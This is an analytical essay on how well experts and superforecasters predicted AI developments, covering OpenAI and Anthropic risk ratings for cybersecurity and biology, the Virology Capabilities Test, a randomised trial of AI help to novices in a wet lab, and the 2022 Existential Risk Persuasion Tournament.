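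The organisers could still resolve the cybersecurity and autonomy questions because OpenAI had rated the relevant models a few weeks before the switch. It rated Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, as medium in cybersecurity and o3-mini, a small model, as medium in autonomy. The new framework has no medium level and no autonomy category, so the organisers would have had no matching ratings to check if OpenAI had released the same models in the summer.

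In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that they would also void the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because OpenAI's new biological and chemical category differed from the old one. But by the time Epoch AI wrote up the results, the organisers had counted the question as a yes. If they had voided it, the group's average score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.26, and its forecasts would have looked clearly better than uninformed guesses.

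Under OpenAI's old rules, a model could reach High in either of two ways: by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or by giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a threat. The new High level keeps a similar criterion for people with basic training, but helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat now counts as Critical. It is therefore reasonable to resolve the old question as yes if a model reaches the new High level. This still required judgement, so Eli Lifland, who was in charge of these rulings, kept his own name off the leaderboard.

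### Why respondents underestimated the biology rating

Many of those who explained their forecasts argued that a model would struggle to come up with a truly new threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right, and OpenAI's later tests support their argument. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security company, tried to design new biological threats with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. They found that it was not significantly better than existing resources for designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

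But a model could get a high rating through either of the two routes, and respondents also doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI considers this doubt the main mistake. Biology experts and superforecasters made a similar mistake in a separate study of how much AI would help people with biological tasks.

Another reason some respondents gave a low number was that they expected OpenAI to under-report its models' abilities, because a high rating brings scrutiny and extra work. Epoch AI thinks this played only a small role, since the same incentive applied to cybersecurity and autonomy, where the group's forecasts leaned in the correct direction. OpenAI ultimately gave the high rating before it had proof that the model deserved one.

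That detail weakens Epoch AI's account of the mistake. Epoch AI says respondents' doubts about help for non-experts were wrong because GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, "seems to have met this bar". OpenAI's own documents from 2025 are more guarded. They show that the company decided to treat its models as High, which was enough for the organisers to settle the question, but not that the models could do what the High level describes.

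### The burden of proof

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. In the accompanying safety report, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI described the classification and the safeguards that came with it as precautionary, because it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model past it even if none looked decisive alone.

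The test results were mixed, so this was a judgement call. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on a virology test, although all of them beat the average human expert. It scored higher than earlier models on questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. Its clearest gains came on questions that required long literature searches. SecureBio, an outside group, gave it ten such questions that o3 usually got wrong. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

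OpenAI also surveyed seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity, asking them to rate the model after three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. But they thought beginners would still need laboratory skills and good judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. They worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice. From these answers alone, a reader could reasonably have argued that the model fell short of High, since that level concerns novices.

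Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. It assigns its models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Unlike OpenAI's, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explicitly states that the company had not determined that the model passed the threshold for help with weapons, but "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and kept Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, at ASL-2.

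So both companies put the burden of proof on safety, and this makes a large difference to a forecaster. Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance that next year's model will give novices real help, and expects the company to apply stronger safeguards whenever it puts that chance above 5%. If the company sees the evidence in roughly the same way, the expert should say 20% when asked about the capability and well over 90% when asked about the rating. (Where the bar should be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost.)

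The respondents' 30% was a poor forecast of the rating, which is what the organisers had asked about. It may still have been a decent estimate of whether a model would help novices build a weapon, but nobody can tell from the outcome. Respondents also had little to guide them, because neither company had made its precautionary decision when the survey closed. Organisers could separate the two questions by asking for one probability that the company will apply the safeguards and another that a controlled trial will show uplift of a stated size.

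### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

The survey has a 2026 edition, which closed on 25 January. AI Futures Project advertised it as covering benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, so it offers no obvious match for OpenAI's ratings, and its forecasts don't fall due until the end of the year. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are still useful for judging what the 2025 outcomes meant. The main ones were:

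| Month (2026) | Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High | Below High |
| July | GPT-5.6 | High | High | Below High |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

The February rating of GPT-5.3-Codex was also a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High capability in cybersecurity but could not rule it out. It had found the previous version of its coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but below High. On social media, however, chief executive Sam Altman described the new model as "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who settled forecasts from Altman's post would record that the model had reached High capability, although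 OpenAI's safety report left this uncertain. The following month, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives OpenAI's July ratings, which were unchanged in every area. In August, OpenAI expressed doubt about Astra, a position similar to the one it had taken on biology a year before. This time the doubt lasted less than four weeks, until tests led by experts resolved it. In the tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them until it could run commands on the underlying computer. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

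In biology, by contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes the High rating as precautionary, 14 months after the release of ChatGPT agent, and adds that laboratory studies of uplift might change that. Astra passed the company's indicative threshold on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative.

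OpenAI's scoring of these tests also reflects the burden of proof. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, which makes it unclear whether it could have answered them, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit. On one set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory work, Astra's raw score of 63% was below the bar of 80%, but counting refusals as successes raised it to 90%. Anyone forecasting whether Astra would pass that test would have needed to know the scoring rule as well as the model's abilities.

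Testers can watch a model break into a computer in a sealed environment, so a cybersecurity rating can go from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding within weeks. A biology rating may stay precautionary for years because testers can't watch a novice make a biological weapon. Forecasts of the two kinds of rating should therefore be recorded separately.

The November change was OpenAI's first High rating in AI self-improvement, given to GPT-6.2 Astra but not to the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Self-improvement replaced part of the old autonomy category, for which the survey's organisers had not asked about any rating above medium. The cybersecurity rating rose even further, from low for o1-preview in December 2024 to Critical for OpenAI's newest model 21 months later, three levels up on the old scale. The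 organisers had asked only about the step from low to medium, and the median respondent gave it a 60% chance.

### Forecasts of court rulings and research grades

Other official decisions make it easier to test expert forecasts, because there are more of these decisions and the rules change less. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Theodore Ruger and colleagues, 2004) compared legal experts with a statistical model at predicting decisions from the US Supreme Court's term that began in October 2002. The experts were 83 law professors and lawyers, who predicted cases in their own fields before the Court heard arguments and could use any information they liked. The model, fitted to 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices, used only six facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from, its area of law and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative.

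The model correctly predicted whether the Court would uphold or overturn the lower court's ruling in 75% of the 68 cases. The experts were right 59% of the time. Guessing "overturned" in every case would usually have been more accurate than the experts, because the Court overturns roughly two-thirds of the rulings it reviews.

The experts predicted individual justices' votes correctly 68% of the time, and the model 67%. But the model was better at predicting the justices in the ideological middle, whose votes settled the close cases. A good record of how those justices had voted before helped more than knowing the law, or even knowing most of the judges. Similarly, forecasting OpenAI's ratings would require knowing how the few executives who approve them treat uncertain evidence, which biologists have no special way of finding out.

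Marcus Munafò and colleagues reported more encouraging results from Britain in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (2015). Every few years, panels of academics grade British universities' research, and the grades help decide how much public money each university gets. Before the 2014 results came out, the researchers set up a prediction market on 33 chemistry departments. Traders bought and sold bets whose prices rose with the expected result, so the final prices combined what the traders knew. These prices broadly matched the panels' grades, even though the traders had no part in the grading.

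Chemistry departments don't change much in a few years, and their grades from the previous round, in 2008, were public. A trader could do well by starting from the old ranking and adjusting it for recent news. That takes some knowledge of the field, but far less than the panels needed to grade the research.

Anyone predicting OpenAI's risk ratings in December 2024 had one year of past ratings to study, and OpenAI changed its rules for assigning them four months later. By comparison, the Supreme Court model had 628 past decisions to learn from, and the traders had a full set of earlier grades.

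## What biology experts expected of AI and what tests found

The AI Digest survey, in which people underestimated OpenAI's biology rating, did not require respondents to know biology. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked related questions in two surveys of biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters. For each survey, a test showed how accurate some of the answers were. In the first survey, most respondents thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030, but a model did so within months. In the second, respondents expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did.

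### The Virology Capabilities Test

The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 279 questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and checked the questions, 172 of which need images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no false ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which reports a separate experiment using the test. (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots.) Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement one right about one time in a thousand, so even specialists' scores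 look low. Virologists who could use the internet, but not AI or their colleagues, averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, and it beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties.

### The 2025 survey

Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025 for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters were invited because of their results in geopolitical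 forecasting tournaments.

The main question was how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Respondents gave a baseline estimate and an estimate for each of 13 hypothetical scenarios in which AI had shown a particular ability by early 2026. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. If AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT, the median rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years. Some other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

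Most respondents expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median date for the VCT was after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit that helped create the VCT, compared o3 with five teams of virologists and found that by April 2025 it already matched the best team. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 abilities, answering long written questions about how to create biological threats.

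The VCT forecast was therefore wrong by more than five years, although it was less than five months old. Part of the mistake was about what AI could already do, since models on public sale had outperformed the average virologist on such questions months before anyone measured it. The respondents could hardly have known this, because nobody had published the test or its results when they answered. They could judge from their knowledge of virology how hard the questions would be for a virologist, but that turned out to be a poor predictor of how hard the questions would be for o3.

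### Did the risk rise fivefold?

The increase to 1.5% in experts' forecast of yearly risk may come only partly from the danger of a model that is good at virology questions. Someone who expects AI to match top virologists in 2032, and is asked to imagine it happening by early 2026, must also imagine AI in general progressing much faster than expected. Part of the increase may come from that faster progress. The survey asked for a single number, so nobody can separate the two effects. Experts therefore may not put the yearly risk at 1.5% now, even though o3 met the condition.

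The institute's second survey allows a rough check of the earlier forecast. It began in August 2025 at the earliest, at least four months after o3 had matched the best team, and it asked 77 people about a similar epidemic in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, far below the forecast of 1.5%, so the experts of early 2025 seem to have overestimated how much o3's result would worry other specialists. The comparison isn't exact, because the respondents were a different group and some may not have heard of the result. The second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but this wider definition should have raised the estimate, if anything.

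*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2026) provides another estimate, using a simple mathematical model based on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. In the model, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates. Their agreement provides weaker support than independent estimates would, because the model already relied on expert judgement and the reviewers were commenting on its conclusions.

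The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into ignoring their safety rules and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders. Nobody can test those two estimates, but a few months later a team in Massachusetts tested whether AI lets beginners do this kind of work at all.

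### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that they recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

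Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a safe virus that can't multiply on its own. Together, these tasks stand in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

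Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, different results for one or two participants could have reversed the order. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

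Results for the single tasks were a little better for AI, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* shows:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

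The largest difference was in growing cells. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% with AI and 63% without, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 2.5% of the time. One such result isn't strong evidence when the researchers tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways. But the AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

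After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model for a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models most likely helped beginners modestly. The trial found no sign of a large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, because it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

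Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Heavier AI users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model.

### What the forecasters expected

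Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks. The published medians can be set beside the outcome, with AI's predicted effect worked out from them:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Success with AI relative to internet only |
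|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Chance could explain why the internet group did worse than forecast. If the true success rate had been the predicted 12%, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The AI group's shortfall was too large for chance to explain. At the predicted rate of 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people is roughly one in a million. Even the superforecasters' prediction of 16% was clearly too high, since at that rate four or fewer people would succeed less than 1% of the time.

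The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both success rates, but they misjudged beginners more than AI. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed using only the internet, more than four times the share that did. Years of practice may have made it hard for them to remember how many ways a beginner can fail. Dividing their median forecast with AI by their median forecast without it gives a relative effect of about 1.3 times, which is lower than the superforecasters' and close to the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. This ratio is a crude measure because it need not match what any single virologist believed.

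The trial's organisers predicted its results less accurately than the median forecaster. When they planned its size, after consulting experts and running pilot tests, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. But they found growing cells was much easier for beginners than they had expected. More than half of the internet group managed it alone, though many people had assumed the skill had to be taught in person.

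### How firm the ranking of the groups is

Parry and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists. None of the differences between groups of forecasters reached the usual 5% level of statistical significance. The closest was for the AI group, where virologists forecast 40% and everyone else forecast 20%; chance would produce a difference that large about 6.5% of the time. For the differences between superforecasters and specialists, that probability was 24% for forecasts about the AI group and 73% for forecasts about the internet group. These tests are a poor match for the published medians because they compare means, which a few extreme answers can distort.

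The researchers also redrew their samples many times to test whether the ranking would hold with a different mix of respondents. In more than 75% of these redraws, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Of the 15 most accurate people across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists.

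This was still one trial with one surprising result. Everyone's forecasts were too high, so whoever gave the lowest numbers came closest, whether through skill or a habit of expecting little to happen. That habit helps in a trial where most people fail, but it is less useful for forecasting AI progress, which superforecasters had underestimated in an earlier tournament.

### How both mistakes fit together

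The first survey asked respondents to predict how well a model would answer written questions by itself, and the second asked what hands-on work beginners would manage with a model's help. AI can improve quickly at answering written questions while making much less difference to what beginners can do in practice.

Specialists wrote the VCT's questions in technical language and included the relevant facts in each one. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the answer makes sense and act on it. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask next, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. YouTube was popular in both groups, which fits this explanation.

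AI performance also varies between written tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows that in August 2025 o3 beat the human average on a set of SecureBio's virology questions. But o3, like ChatGPT agent, scored below the median scientist on the test about faulty laboratory protocols. The experts' forecasts would have looked less inaccurate if the survey had asked when AI would pass that test instead.

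The experiment by Zhang and Knight's team shows that the benefit of AI depends heavily on the task. In it, 57 beginners worked on eight sets of written and computer-based biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also scored higher than experts without AI on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models came from the same period as those in the Active Site trial, and several were identical, so better AI can't explain why the effect was so much larger here. However, the design was weaker than that trial's, because only ten people did most of the written tests, they switched between AI and the internet from one task to the next, and everyone knew when they had AI. Even so, the uncertainty range for the gain in accuracy is 2.6 to 6.9 times, which leaves little doubt that AI helped.

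Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than beginners who used them. So beginners don't get everything a model can provide, even on tasks that need no laboratory work. A model's high score on the VCT can therefore be genuine and still lead readers to overestimate how much the model helps a beginner.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these experiments that AI may help far more with digital work than with physical work. It adds that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in who succeeded at growing cells, but nearly all their participants were close to beginners.

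Bad advice from the models also played a part. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that needs no manual skill. The trial had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options at once, and in their last attempt 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method.

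Of the 29 people left with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. That rate may overstate beginners' hands-on ability, since people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. But it means manual skill was not the only thing holding beginners back in 2025. The models were sometimes wrong about a problem they could have solved on paper, and the beginners couldn't tell.

### How little the result changed the risk estimates

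Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the 77 forecasters what had happened in the trial and asked them again how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and dropped to 0.10%.

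The forecasters had good reasons not to change their estimates much. An attack takes more than laboratory skill, and the survey's definition included accidents at professional laboratories, which have little to do with whether chatbots help beginners. But their own answers suggest that the trial should have mattered somewhat more. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, their median risk estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did. By that reckoning, learning that the success rate was 5% when they had expected 27% should have cut their estimates by more than half, but the median fell by a third.

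The forecasters disagreed with each other by far more than the change. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey. By then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results, and the answers may have influenced them as much as the results did.

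The forecasters also agreed closely about what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030, and half of them gave a number between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. They seem to have taken the published 2025 rate and added a little. But the trial measured that rate much less precisely than their agreement would suggest, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

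### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so those forecasts remain untested. Some evidence suggests 7% may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. Both changes would help beginners in particular. If more beginners started with a workable plan, more would probably finish the DNA task, where only 16% of the AI group succeeded. They would still have to do the hands-on work, and failing any one core task means failing the whole sequence.

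Scores on the VCT have kept rising. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 57% in April 2026, compared with 48% for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online digest of the safety report. These scores are weak evidence about beginners, since models had already outscored the experts a year before. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that the test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

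Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could help trained biologists write a plan for a demanding virology procedure. Plans averaged 5.6 critical errors with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, so progress wasn't steady. Nobody using Mythos Preview produced a complete plan. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, judges found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

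By September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. That conclusion may well be right, but it is stronger than the 2025 trial supports. It is based on written tests and exercises, and the trial showed that results on these can be much better than results in the lab.

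### What a classification based on the surveys would have looked like

The first survey was more useful for identifying which abilities to watch for than for predicting when AI would have them. Suppose a regulator in February 2025 had planned to require stronger safeguards once AI matched a top team of virologists. If it had relied on the survey's dates, it would have put the work off until about 2030, but a model met the condition in April 2025, before the regulator would have written any rules. The experts had also said this ability would raise the risk fivefold, so the regulator could have ignored their dates and tested the latest models against the VCT.

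Relying on the second survey would have led to the opposite mistake. Its median forecasts of a beginner's chance of success were 27% with AI and 12% without, so a reviewer could have recorded that mid-2025 models more than doubled that chance. If the reviewer had to show real uplift before placing a model in a higher category, they would have acted on an effect that the trial, the best available experiment, did not detect.

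Under the precautionary standard that OpenAI and Anthropic applied in 2025, a reviewer could have kept the same safeguards whether they relied on the survey's mistaken forecasts or waited for the trial's result. The trial could not rule out a doubling of success, and it did not cover better-trained users or the tools that people later build around a model.

The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's authors. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the written tests that companies use between trials. It also proposes building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

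## The 2022 existential risk tournament and later forecasts of AI progress

Each of the two biology surveys had only one or two checkable forecasts. A 2022 tournament covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease, and 38 of its questions now have answers. Its participants underestimated AI progress, as most forecasters have done since. The results so far also don't support an assumption behind many expert surveys, that the people who forecast the near future well are the ones to trust about the distant future.

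### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, about half were superforecasters and half were specialists in the risks under discussion. (Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those numbers are probably the wrong way round. In all, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished, which matches the reported dropout rates of 19% and 51% only if 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started.)

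The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the two sides argued before forecasting again. Participants debated 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers. The institute later counted 172, presumably by treating each date or part of a question separately.

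The organisers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, they instead paid for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, for arguments that persuaded others, and for correct guesses about other participants' answers.

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed.

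The experts' answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed no experts in his groups with substantial knowledge of machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI.

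### What participants missed about AI

Four of the resolved AI questions concerned test results. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY a reading test with long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probability that each group had put on what happened:

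| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the chances each group gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred, a well-calibrated group should average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups were well below that, superforecasters much more so than experts.

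The four results amount to little more than one surprise, because the same rapid progress in language models raised scores on all four tests. That progress came after participants gave their last forecasts, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also missed other signs of it. For example, the superforecasters' median estimate for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak in 2023 suggested that OpenAI had already spent $63 million on GPT-4.

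The experts' advantage seems to have come from taking fast progress more seriously, since their forecasts for the same three tests in 2030 were almost the same as the superforecasters'. But they also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have expected faster change in general and been right about AI by luck.

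### Individuals, medians and simple rules

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and chance could easily explain the difference. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

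Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change works well for the number of countries with nuclear weapons but very badly for AI test scores, so its success here is no reason to use it for AI.

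The median forecast of the whole group was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical member, which would put it at roughly the 84th percentile. It may have narrowly beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Medians help because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so they can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as the superforecasters did about the olympiad.

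### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about risks by 2100. For every risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be significant, so a weak link could still exist. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which would make a real link harder to detect.

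The result is a problem for performance weighting. Suppose half of a 100-member panel put the chance of some disaster at 0.5% and the other half at 5%, for an average of 2.75%. If accurate forecasters are equally common in both halves, keeping only the 25 members with the best records will leave the average about the same but make it look better founded than it is.

Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The two sides mostly agreed about what would happen by 2024, so the accuracy of their near-term forecasts could hardly show which side is right about 2100.

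A question on which the camps disagree would be more useful. One example is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will say by 2030 that we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does say so, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

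The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but this doesn't show that their higher estimates of AI risk are more accurate. Their median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. Different expectations about progress weren't the main reason for this gap. Most participants in both groups thought AGI would exist by 2100, and when the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that it would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose only to 1%.

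Skill at predicting other participants' answers may also indicate good judgement. The tournament participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The most accurate forecasters in the later biology study also saw less risk. Both findings are weak evidence, because predicting other forecasters' answers takes knowledge of forecasters, and the accuracy ranking in the biology study depended heavily on one trial.

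### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest respondents predicted most 2025 test scores well but underestimated progress on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. They expected a best score of 60%, and the actual best score was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

The Forecasting Research Institute has started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every few months. Its second round ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and the 277 experts who replied included computer scientists, people from industry, economists and think-tank researchers, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

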